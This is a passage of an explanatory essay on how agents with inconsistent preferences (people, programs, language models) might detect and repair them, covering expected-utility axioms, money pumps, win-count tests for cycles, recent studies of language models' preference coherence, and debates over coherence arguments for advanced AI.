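# How agents with inconsistent preferences can repair themselves, and how limited self-knowledge constrains them

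## What inconsistent preferences are and what repairing them involves

An agent's preferences are inconsistent when there is no way to score the options so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its score is higher. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Decision theorists, who study how agents should choose, have worked out in some detail what consistency requires, and people often fail to meet those requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who sincerely plans to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes near, spends the money on one more small indulgence.

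An agent that finds such a conflict in itself may attempt self-repair, which means changing its own preferences or choices to remove the conflict. Neither a human being nor a neural network can look inside itself and read off a list of what it prefers. This is an obstacle to self-repair even for a machine that can edit its own program.

### The axioms and the theorem

The usual standard of consistency comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. (A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome.) Write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B when it strictly prefers A, and A ∼ B when it is indifferent, which means that both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold. Write pA + (1−p)B for a lottery that yields A with probability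 p and B otherwise. Coherent preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- *Transitivity*: comparisons carry over. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it settles the matter. If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C.
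- *Independence*: adding the same third possibility to both sides changes nothing. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Continuity is the axiom people tend to resist, since few would say they would risk death for $10. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out.

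Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, a number for each outcome, such that

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

EU(A), the expected utility of A, is the sum of the utilities of A's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The utility function u is unique except for its zero point and unit, so if u fits the preferences, a·u + b also fits them for any positive a and any b.

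We can work out a person's utilities from her choices, without asking how much she likes each option. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, and offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between the other two cities. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

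Because the theorem runs in both directions, an agent that violates even one axiom has no such function. The theorem does not show that the agent will suffer for it. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* stresses that exploitation and loss appear nowhere in the theorem, and that bringing them in requires a separate argument with its own assumptions.

### Four ways for preferences to fail

The simplest failure is a preference cycle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jay has three job offers. Job A is very stimulating but pays badly, job B is fairly stimulating and pays decently, and job C is dull but pays very well. He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the difference in pay is too small to make him give up the more interesting work. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large. A utility function representing these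 preferences would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Cycles like this are easy to miss, partly because each preference is reasonable on its own.

An agent has incomplete preferences when it cannot rank some of its options against each other. Kay, for example, cannot rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month course in oil painting. Adding a seventh day to the holiday doesn't help her decide, although she prefers seven days to six. This means she is not indifferent between the original options. If she were, any small improvement to one would make her prefer it, just as an extra dollar would decide a choice between two pots of ten dollars each. No assignment of numbers to the three options can reproduce her preferences.

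Whether gaps exist depends on what a preference is. Some economists equate preference with choice, so on their view Kay has no gap, because she must eventually do something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, so Kay can have a gap if she has not made that judgement. The difference matters to an agent trying to learn about itself from its own behaviour, because a single arbitrary pick could come from either indifference or a gap. The agent can tell which only by making further choices with slightly better or worse options.

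Violations of Independence are harder to see. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one ticket from a hundred, and the prizes are these:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because they do not want to risk leaving with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. Many of the same people prefer L3 to L4, where they may well leave with nothing whichever they choose. Within each pair, the last column is identical. Without that column, L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4, so Independence requires anyone who prefers L2 to L1 to prefer L4 to L3 as well. In terms of utilities, preferring L2 to L1 means that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500)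 + 0.01·u($0), and preferring L3 to L4 means that 0.34·u($2,400) is less than that sum. Many people who accept Independence in the abstract still see nothing irrational in these choices when shown the example.

An agent can have time-inconsistent preferences without violating any of the four axioms on any given day. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that divides the value of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the number of days until the reward arrives. On Tuesday the agent will choose between 16 units of money that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values the 16 at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30/3 = 10, so it wants its later self to wait. On Tuesday it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16, even though it has learned nothing new since Monday.

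Economists' standard formula avoids this by multiplying value by a fixed factor δ, between 0 and 1, for each day of delay. Monday's comparison of δ·16 with δ²·30 then always gives the same result as Tuesday's comparison of 16 with δ·30. Under the other formula, the agent has a valid utility function on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. Miller and Yampolskiy liken the disagreement to one between two people who could both be rational. The conflict is between the agent's selves at different times, so examining either day's preferences alone would not reveal it.

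### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with but less money. The essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives an example. A diner who is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

1. The seller offers pineapple instead for one cent. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she pays.
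2. Before the slice arrives, the seller offers onion in place of pineapple at no charge. She prefers onion and accepts.
3. The seller then offers mushroom in place of onion, again at no charge, and she accepts that too.

She now has the mushroom slice she was going to get anyway, and she is a cent poorer. A hundred rounds would cost her a dollar. The one extra assumption is that she prefers pineapple to mushroom enough to pay something for the exchange. Any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings would have protected her, and nothing in the story favours one over another.

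The diner loses because she treats each offer as if it were the last. If she had known about all three in advance, she could have reasoned backwards from the last one. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second means ending up with mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she should stop at pineapple, having paid a cent for a slice she likes better. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) grants that such foresight defeats the standard pump, but constructs another that works even against agents who have it.

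In the pizza example, the seller announces three offers in advance. The diner can first pay a cent to keep her mushroom slice and end the dealing. If she declines, she can swap mushroom for onion and end it there. If she declines that too, she can swap mushroom for pineapple. She would keep her slice for free if she refused all three, but she knows she would accept the pineapple. Refusing onion therefore means getting pineapple, and she prefers onion, so she would take the onion. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting onion, and she prefers mushroom to onion even at the cost of a cent. So she pays to keep the slice she already had, knowing which offers would follow if she didn't.

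Gaps in an agent's preferences leave her less exposed to loss. Kay might give up the seven-day holiday for the painting course, then give up the course for the six-day holiday, and so lose a day at the beach for nothing. But she doesn't prefer what she gets in either swap to what she gives up, so she could decline both without acting against her preferences. Whether the prospect of such losses gives an agent a reason to change is a separate and contested question.

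### Three kinds of access to oneself

Behavioural access is self-knowledge gained only by observing one's own behaviour, as an outsider could. Buchak notes in *Decision Theory* that it is not clear whether people can find their exact utilities by introspection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result makes introspection unnecessary for a consistent agent, because its choices between pairs of lotteries are enough to reconstruct its whole utility function. The traveller's 3/4 for Bangkok is an example of a utility found this way.

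The method assumes that the agent's preferences already satisfy the axioms, so it fails for the agents that need repair. If the pizza diner tries it, the answer depends on where she begins. If she starts with her preferences for onion over pineapple and pineapple over mushroom, she will conclude that she likes onion best. If she starts with mushroom over onion and onion over pineapple, she will conclude that she likes mushroom best.

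Introspective access is knowledge of one's own states that does not come from watching one's behaviour and that an outsider with the same data would lack. Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, mention introspection as first-person evidence, unavailable to others, about how an agent sees a decision. Buchak describes a long-running disagreement between philosophers who think utility corresponds to something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, and others who regard it as a convenient way of summarising preferences. If the second group is right, a person may find particular likings through introspection but not a utility function, because the mind does not contain one.

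Code access is the ability to read one's own program. It does not by itself include understanding what one reads.

A human has behavioural access, as far as memory allows, and some introspective access, whose reliability is disputed, but no code access. At the other extreme, a short program might store its preferences in a table: onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, mushroom over onion. If the program can read its own code, it can find the cycle by following the entries, without making any trades.

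A neural network falls between the two. It is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted little by little. It has behavioural access if it can consult a record of its past outputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether it has any introspective access. If someone gave it a file containing its own weights, it would fully meet the definition of code access.

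A model could not read its preferences from the file of its own weights. Each weight is a number that scales a signal passing from one part of the network to another. No line in the file records that the model prefers onion to pineapple; the preference exists only in what the whole calculation produces when the choice comes up. The obvious way to find the preference is to run the network on the question and see which topping it outputs, but this is only a more roundabout form of behavioural access, and it covers one question in one wording. A person with a complete wiring diagram of her brain would have the same difficulty reading her taste in pizza from it.

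### The steps of self-repair

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions that must hold before the threat of loss will make an agent more coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it is a logical relation among preferences the agent cannot easily access. The likely loss must be big enough to deserve attention, and the agent must want to avoid it and be able to change its own preferences. Even then, it would have to work out which change to make and whether the change had succeeded.

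The pizza diner would have to take all six of these steps. First, she has to notice the conflict, though the three preferences may never come up on the same evening. Second, she has to decide whether to remove it, since keeping all three tastes might be worth losing a cent now and then. Third, she has to find out what she prefers, and how strongly, using whatever self-knowledge she has. Fourth, she has to choose which preference to reverse, since reversing any one of the three breaks the cycle and the cycle does not show which one it should be. Fifth, she has to make the change last, which is even harder for an agent like the one with the Monday plan, who will want to undo it on Tuesday. Finally, she has to check that the cycle has gone and that the new preference has not created another one involving a topping she forgot to consider.

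## Noticing that one's preferences conflict

An agent with only behavioural access cannot count on its conflicting choices coming up together, so it has to test itself by offering itself every pair of options, writing down what it picks, and searching the record for cycles.

### Counting wins

With three options, the agent can check by eye whether its choices are transitive. With more, it can count how many other options it chose each option over. If it preferred one option in every pair, its choices are transitive exactly when no two options have the same count.

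To see why, suppose there are n options and the choices are transitive. The options then form a ranking in which the top one has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on down to 0, so the counts all differ. Conversely, suppose the counts all differ. There are n of them, all whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, so each of those numbers appears once. The option with n − 1 wins beat every other option, and the option with n − 2 wins lost only to that one. Continuing down the list, every option beat all those with lower counts, so the choices are transitive.

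The counts also reveal how many cycles of three there are. In a cyclic triple each option beats one of the others. In a transitive triple exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with s wins is at the top of one transitive triple for each pair of options it beat, and there are C(s,2) = s(s − 1)/2 such pairs. There are C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples altogether, so

number of cyclic triples = C(n,3) − Σ C(s,2),

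where the sum runs over the win counts of all the options.

An agent doesn't need to search separately for cycles of more than three options. If it picks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, it must also choose between A and C. Picking C makes a cycle of A, B and C, and picking A makes a cycle of A, C and D. The same argument shortens any longer cycle until only three options remain.

Suppose the pizza diner adds olives to her three toppings. She takes olives over pineapple, but takes both onion and mushroom over olives. Onion and mushroom now have two wins each, and pineapple and olives have one each. Four options make four triples. C(2,2) is 1 and C(1,2) is 0, so she subtracts 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 from the four triples, which leaves two cyclic triples. One is the cycle she already had. The other is pineapple over mushroom, mushroom over olives, and olives over pineapple. The counts don't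 show which triples are cyclic, so she has to find them in her record.

The test requires many more choices as the list grows. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. An agent that counts wins doesn't have to inspect the triples, but it still has to make the 4,950 choices. A sorting procedure could rank a hundred options with fewer than 600 choices, but it assumes that the preferences contain no cycles, which is what the agent wants to test. Once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, the procedure places A above C without a further choice, so an agent with cyclic preferences would get a ranking that doesn't reveal the cycle.

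The three pairwise choices among three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. An agent that flipped a coin for every pair would therefore find about a quarter of its triples cyclic, or roughly 40,000 of the 161,700.

### What the test needs

To notice that its preferences conflict, an agent needs to remember its choices. A language model usually starts each conversation with no memory of the others, so it could make every choice in a cycle, each in a separate conversation, and have no chance to notice. In the experiments on language models described below, the researchers recorded the models' choices, and the models did not test themselves.

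The options must also stay the same from one choice to the next. If the diner regards "onion when I could have had pineapple" and "onion when I could have had mushroom" as different options, no option appears in two of her choices, so her choices cannot form a cycle. Sometimes such a distinction is fair. A guest who takes an apple from a full bowl but leaves the last one is not being inconsistent, because taking the last apple is rude. But an agent that can redescribe its options afterwards can explain away any cycle, so it should settle the descriptions beforehand.

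Random errors can make consistent preferences look cyclic. Suppose an agent ranks A over B over C, but picks the wrong option from a pair with probability e. The triple looks cyclic if the agent errs only on A against C, which has probability e(1 − e)², or if it errs on both of the other pairs but not on that one, which has probability e²(1 − e). These add up to e(1 − e). If the agent errs on one choice in ten, that is 9%, so with a hundred options it would find about 14,500 false cycles. Repeating each choice would remove most of these but leave any real cycles. If the agent made each choice five times and went by the majority, its error rate would fall below 1% and the number of false cycles to about 1,400, but this would take 24,750 choices.

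Repetition works less well for people, who may remember their first answer and give it again. Slips are also more likely in some comparisons than in others. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) summarise research in which people's intransitive judgements were concentrated among options of nearly equal value. Gross violations of transitivity were rare once the researchers allowed for noise. An agent that finds a cycle among options it values almost equally should therefore suspect noise first.

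A gap in the agent's preferences can also look like a cycle. If the test forces Kay to choose between her holidays and the painting course, she may happen to pick the six-day holiday over the course and the course over the seven-day holiday. Since she prefers seven days to six, her record then contains a cycle, but two of its three choices were arbitrary. Repeated trials would expose this if her arbitrary picks varied, but not if she had a habit, such as always taking the option on the left.

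### Incoherence as a failure of self-knowledge

Counting wins compares the agent's choices with an axiom, but philosophers have also asked what makes attitudes incoherent. Worsnip (2018), in *What is (In)coherence?*, calls a set of attitudes incoherent when anyone who held them all would be disposed to give up at least one under full transparency, meaning that she could see plainly that she held them. This disposition must also be part of what it is to have those attitudes. Someone might believe both that a shop is open and that it is closed, so long as she never thinks of both at once. If she did think of both and felt no pull to drop either, we would doubt that she really believed them.

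This account defines incoherence partly in terms of self-knowledge. It explains how the diner's cycle can last for years, since a disposition can go unexercised while she doesn't see all three preferences together. It also means that an agent with only behavioural access never quite meets the condition, because it has to infer its preferences from its choices. If it reviews its past choices and isn't inclined to change anything, its preferences may be compatible, or it may still not see them clearly.

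On this view, preferences can violate an axiom without being incoherent. People who stand by their choices in Allais's lotteries have preferences that violate Independence, but those preferences are not incoherent in Worsnip's sense if they would still stand by their choices under full transparency.

Fink (2022), in *What (in)coherence is not*, objects that the account is not fully general, because it does not let us assess every combination of attitudes. He also objects that it makes an agent incoherent merely for holding a single attitude. The belief "I have preferences that I am unaware of" illustrates how such problems could arise. Under full transparency a person would give this belief up, because it would no longer be true. It would therefore seem incoherent by itself, and so would any larger set that included it, whatever else the set contained.

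A defender could reply that she drops the belief because she has learned it is false, not because of anything in the belief's nature. The example is still awkward, since the belief is both true and sensible for an agent with limited access to itself.

Freedom from conflict may also be too low a standard. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that attitudes can be neither coherent nor incoherent, because random, unrelated attitudes do not conflict but do not support one another either. The win-count test has this limitation, because a diner who drew her ranking of toppings from a hat would pass it.

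### Measuring coherence in language models

Much of the recent work on language models' preferences builds on *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They made models choose between pairs of described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and checked whether a utility function could account for the answers. To allow for noise, they assumed that each outcome has a fixed score plus some random variation at each choice. They reported that more capable models had more coherent preferences. However, the models only stated their preferences, and their answers had no consequences.

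In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave choices a consequence by making 20 models start work on whatever they chose. One set of options consisted of 200 questions, most of them from the website Quora. The researchers divided these into 20 groups of 10 and compared questions only within a group. This took 900 comparisons per model instead of the 19,900 needed to compare every pair, but it could not detect cycles that spanned groups. The share of triples that were cyclic was lower in models that scored higher on a general index of capability (r = −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect downward line).

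Some of those cycles arose largely because several models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. The bias was most extreme in Llama 3.3 70B on a set of occupational tasks called GDPval, with odds of about 257 to 1 in favour of the first option. Because the researchers shuffled the order at random, a model that always took the first option would in effect choose at random, and about a quarter of its triples would be cyclic. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60. On GDPval it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42).

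They consider the unfiltered results more representative, arguing that a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure incoherence. But an agent trying to repair itself needs to know the cause, because a model that takes the first option regardless of content has no conflicting preferences to resolve. The agent could check for this by making each choice twice, with the options in reverse order the second time.

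A model can also pass a test for cycles because the test leaves out the options that would expose one. Suppose it prefers A to B, and prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A. Transitivity then requires it to prefer A+ to B, but we can check this only if the test includes A+. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, added such options. They turned each outcome they took from Mazeika and colleagues into a ladder of seven statements, ordered from the worst version to the best. After discarding ladders whose order was doubtful, they had 100.

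They compared every statement on a ladder with 30 fixed statements from outside it, repeating each comparison 20 times and reversing the order in half of the repeats. This gave seven win rates for each ladder against each fixed statement. For a coherent model, the win rate should never fall as the ladder statement improves. The table shows how often this held for the models they tested both with and without reasoning (writing out deliberation before answering).

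| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped most of these models, and helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model the most, but it made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse. The average across all 16 configurations in the study was 59.5%. When the models directly compared two statements from the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time, but they often failed to apply that judgement when comparing those statements with something else.

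The measure is strict, since one small dip among seven win rates counts as a failure. A smooth rising curve fitted most of the results well, so the models generally responded in the right direction. The measure can also be too generous, since a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes because its win rate stays at zero and never falls. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, so its high scores may partly reflect choices that the ladder's changes did not affect.

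Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from capability, noting that GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. This need not contradict the trend that Wang and colleagues found, because the tests differ. One counts cycles among fixed options, while the other changes an option and checks whether the preference carries over. A model could improve at one without improving at the other. Ajayi and colleagues' sample was also narrower, since six of the 16 configurations came from the GPT-5.4 family. Their finding that models were less consistent about religion and personal freedom than about life and species also calls for caution, because only one ladder concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom.

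An agent can rank its options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much more it values one than another. Suppose it values B at $20 more than A, and C at $20 more than B, but values C at only $30 more than A when it compares the two directly. Its ranking has no cycle, and each option wins a different number of pairwise comparisons. Yet it would pay $19 to exchange A for B, pay another $19 to exchange B for C, and then accept $31 to go back to A. This money pump leaves the agent with the option it started with and $7 less.

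Ford and colleagues looked for this kind of inconsistency in six models. They described a person's tastes and asked each model what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also presented pairs of priced offers and asked how much one price would have to change before the person was indifferent. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $320. The first ticket is worth $100 more than it costs and the second $130 more, so the price of the second could rise by $30 before the person stopped preferring it. If the model instead answers $60, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

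The researchers put each question to a model 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation alone would not explain a failure. All six models failed the overall test. The best-fitting set of values missed the average answers by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

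These models were judging what someone else would pay, so the results are more about the consistency of their judgements than about their own preferences. The test also assumes that an option's overall worth is its dollar value minus its price, which rules out cases where a tight budget changes how much a dollar matters. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so their data can't show whether the models were less consistent than the people they stood in for.

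### When a cycle comes from several rankings

Repeating each choice removes random slips, but it does not remove a cycle produced by an agent that switches between rankings. Suppose the diner has three moods, each equally common, and a strict ranking for each:

- onion, then pineapple, then mushroom
- pineapple, then mushroom, then onion
- mushroom, then onion, then pineapple

She picks onion over pineapple in two moods out of three, pineapple over mushroom in two out of three, and mushroom over onion in two out of three. If she keeps records for a year and goes by the majority, she will find a cycle, even though she was consistent in each mood. More repetitions would only make the pattern clearer. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in elections, where voters who each have a consistent ranking can produce a cycle when we add up their votes.

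In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that many cycles in language models arise in this way. They had seven models compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks: judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger, and which isotope had the longer half-life. They used four wordings of each question, presented each pair in both orders, and sampled repeated answers.

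The researchers first checked whether a single ranking with random errors could explain the answers. Under that explanation, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A is further ahead of C than of B. In nearly every combination of model and task, the answers fell short of this by more than chance could explain. The shortfall remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed, so changes in wording and a bias towards the first option do not fully explain it.

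Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. The probability of choosing option i over option j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

Here πₖ is how often ranking k is used, θᵢₖ is the score of option i in that ranking, and αₖ is the chance that the choice is a coin flip rather than a comparison of scores. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted those choices from the rest. Several rankings usually predicted the hidden choices at least as well as one did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

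Some of the switching concerned facts rather than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking, but third in two other rankings that together accounted for 41% of its comparisons. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. A cycle involving Denver would suggest that the model was confused about population, which looking up the figure would fix.

Mixtures of rankings do not explain all of the inconsistency. The fitted model used a single ranking for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, but Gemma's answers departed from that ranking by more than random slips would explain. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from slips that are correlated across options, and have no independent evidence that the rankings correspond to anything inside the models.

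An agent therefore cannot tell from a cycle in the record alone what is wrong. If the cycle comes from random slips, the agent has nothing to repair. If the agent holds all three preferences at once, it must give one up to be consistent. If the agent switches between several rankings, each preference already belongs to a consistent ranking, and reversing one preference would not stop the switching. The diner with three moods can still lose money to a patient seller, but her problem is that her rankings differ from mood to mood, much as the Monday and Tuesday selves differed about waiting for the larger reward.

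She could learn more by making all three choices in one sitting. If she holds a real cycle, it will appear every time. If her mood lasts for the whole sitting, no cycle will appear. If her mood changes at random before each choice, a cycle will appear in a third of her sittings ((2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3). The same check is harder to interpret for a language model, because its earlier answers remain in the conversation and it may keep later ones consistent with them. Chawla and colleagues asked for each comparison separately, so their results don't show whether a model keeps the same ranking throughout a conversation.

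## Deciding whether to become consistent

Suppose the pizza diner has repeated her choices, ruled out slips and changes of mood, and found that she really holds all three preferences. She now has to decide whether to change any of them. The usual argument is that she will want to, because the cycle costs her money she would rather keep.

### The argument for reform

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007 and 2008, in papers about machines that can improve themselves. A machine with cyclic preferences wastes resources by cycling through the same options, which leaves it less to spend on whatever else it wants. It therefore has a reason to keep changing its preferences until no such losses remain. Omohundro concluded that the machine would end up maximising expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay is the source of the pizza example, later developed the argument.

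In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) restates the argument as a prediction about AI systems roughly as capable as people. The first premise is that a series of trades can lead any agent that violates one of the four axioms to a guaranteed loss. The second is that advanced AI will avoid such losses, because its developers will work hard to make it competent, and a competent agent doesn't keep losing things for nothing. If both premises are true, advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms and so will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

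Bales finds that the premise about losses fails for Continuity. Suppose an agent prefers $10 to nothing, and nothing to dying, but would not accept any risk of death for $10. If it also prefers $9.99 to nothing, it must prefer a certain $9.99 to a gamble that pays $10 but carries a tiny chance of death. So it would pay a cent to remove a chance of death, whether that chance is one in ten or one in a billion. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The agent pays the same price for an ever smaller benefit, but it does get something for its money, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss. Although the agent has no utility function, the threat of being money-pumped gives it no reason to acquire one.

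According to *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Omohundro's own derivation has further gaps because it leaves out Completeness and Continuity. Without Completeness, it treats preferences without cycles as if they must form a full ranking.

### An incentive of unknown strength

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, defends a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace treats the threat of loss as an incentive, which an agent may or may not act on. The incentive can work through the agent reforming itself, its makers reforming it, or more consistent competitors doing better than it does.

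Grace does not claim to know how strong the incentive is. In hundreds of thousands of years it has not made people consistent, since they still violate Independence in Allais's lotteries. She warns against assuming that machines will be equally slow to change, because how hard it is to reform depends on the mechanisms available for doing so. People may also have faced pressures toward inconsistency, since hypocrisy, for example, can benefit a social animal.

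The incentive also applies only where preferences conflict. Suppose an agent will give fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays but only ten on other days. This is odd but not inconsistent, because a red ball on Tuesday and a red ball on Wednesday can be different goods. The agent has no reason of its own to change, though its owner might. If she would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have done worse than they could have.

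### Whether behaviour alone can be inconsistent

Grace was responding to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching maximises a function that gives 1 to whatever the creature actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where he started with less money, but no one has exploited him, because he wanted the trip.

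The same defence applies to an agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A forever, paying each time. *A confusion about preference orderings* notes that such an agent may simply like that history of the world. The money pump shows a fault only if the agent's preferences are about which state it is in at each moment.

Grace replies that consistency depends on the preferences an agent actually has, not on ones an observer could invent for it. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are parked, but only the second couple has a conflict to settle, and we would expect their car to move eventually.

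She gives a similar example with a software assistant. It agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. If the assistant just likes agreeing to things, nothing has gone wrong. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and save money, and it weighs these goals differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

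In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah explained that he had been arguing against the claim that we can infer from an agent's intelligence that it cares about anything. He accepts that an agent that already cares about reasonably simple things has a reason to pursue them more consistently. Grace agreed that getting from intelligence to caring about something was a separate step. The diner's case doesn't require that step, because she already cares about pizza and money.

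Another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, raised a harder problem for Grace's reply. She appeals to an agent's inner preferences, but then describes them as tendencies to act in certain ways. Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when the number reaches zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people die of too much damage, but we still wouldn't know what it meant for a real person to have more health points. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that such a score would be very useful if doctors could use it to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would not help anyone design an artificial liver.

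The diner can use a utility function to see that something is wrong with her choices. But to repair herself, she has to change whatever produces those choices, which the utility function doesn't describe.

The diner can at least test the excuse that she enjoys going round in circles, and she needs only behavioural access to do so. She can offer herself a single choice between keeping the mushroom slice and paying a cent to swap it twice and get it back. The traveller would buy a return ticket to Paris because she wants the trip, even though it ends where it began. If the diner would not pay for her round trip, she did not want the sequence of swaps for its own sake, and her three preferences conflict.

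### The apple puzzle

Even an agent with a real conflict may have no reason to remove it. Grace says in a footnote that she is not sure a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. AI Impacts likewise notes that an agent might take its losses as a sign that losing money is good, because the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that are each good.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can sell one apple for $2, then buy two apples at $1 each. It was indifferent about every trade, so it seems to be indifferent between one apple and two. It could repeat the process to reach four apples, or eight. It could also make the reverse trades, buying an apple for $2 and selling it for $1, and lose a dollar even though it was indifferent about each trade.

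These trades can take the agent from any combination of apples and dollars to any other. Selling an apple for $2 and buying it back for $1 adds a dollar and leaves the number of apples unchanged, so an extra dollar makes no difference to the agent. Since an apple is worth $1 to it, an extra apple makes no difference either. The inconsistency also affects anything else with a price. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth both one apple and two apples. Similarly, in classical logic, anyone who accepts a contradiction can derive every other statement from it.

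This agent can argue that it should become more consistent, because it would then stop losing money. But it can equally argue that losing the money was fine, because it was content with the trades that led to the loss. It could even defend becoming less consistent in the same way. If everything is worth the same to the agent, it has no basis for preferring one change to another.

A preference for consistency would not settle whether an agent should become consistent, because the agent would still have to weigh it against its other preferences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly asks, in ethics, why people who think that values depend on our own attitudes should bother to make theirs systematic. He finds two possible answers unsatisfying, that they simply prefer consistency and that they want to avoid money pumps.

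The puzzle assumes transitivity, though, which is the axiom this agent violates. The agent made each trade separately, and we chained its indifferences together to conclude that it was indifferent between one apple and two. If we ask it directly, it may say that it prefers two apples to one. The agent need not accept our conclusion that it values everything equally, because we derived that using an axiom it doesn't follow.

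### Keeping the damage in one place

People with slightly inconsistent preferences don't behave as if they valued everything equally. One explanation is that their inconsistencies affect only some of their preferences.

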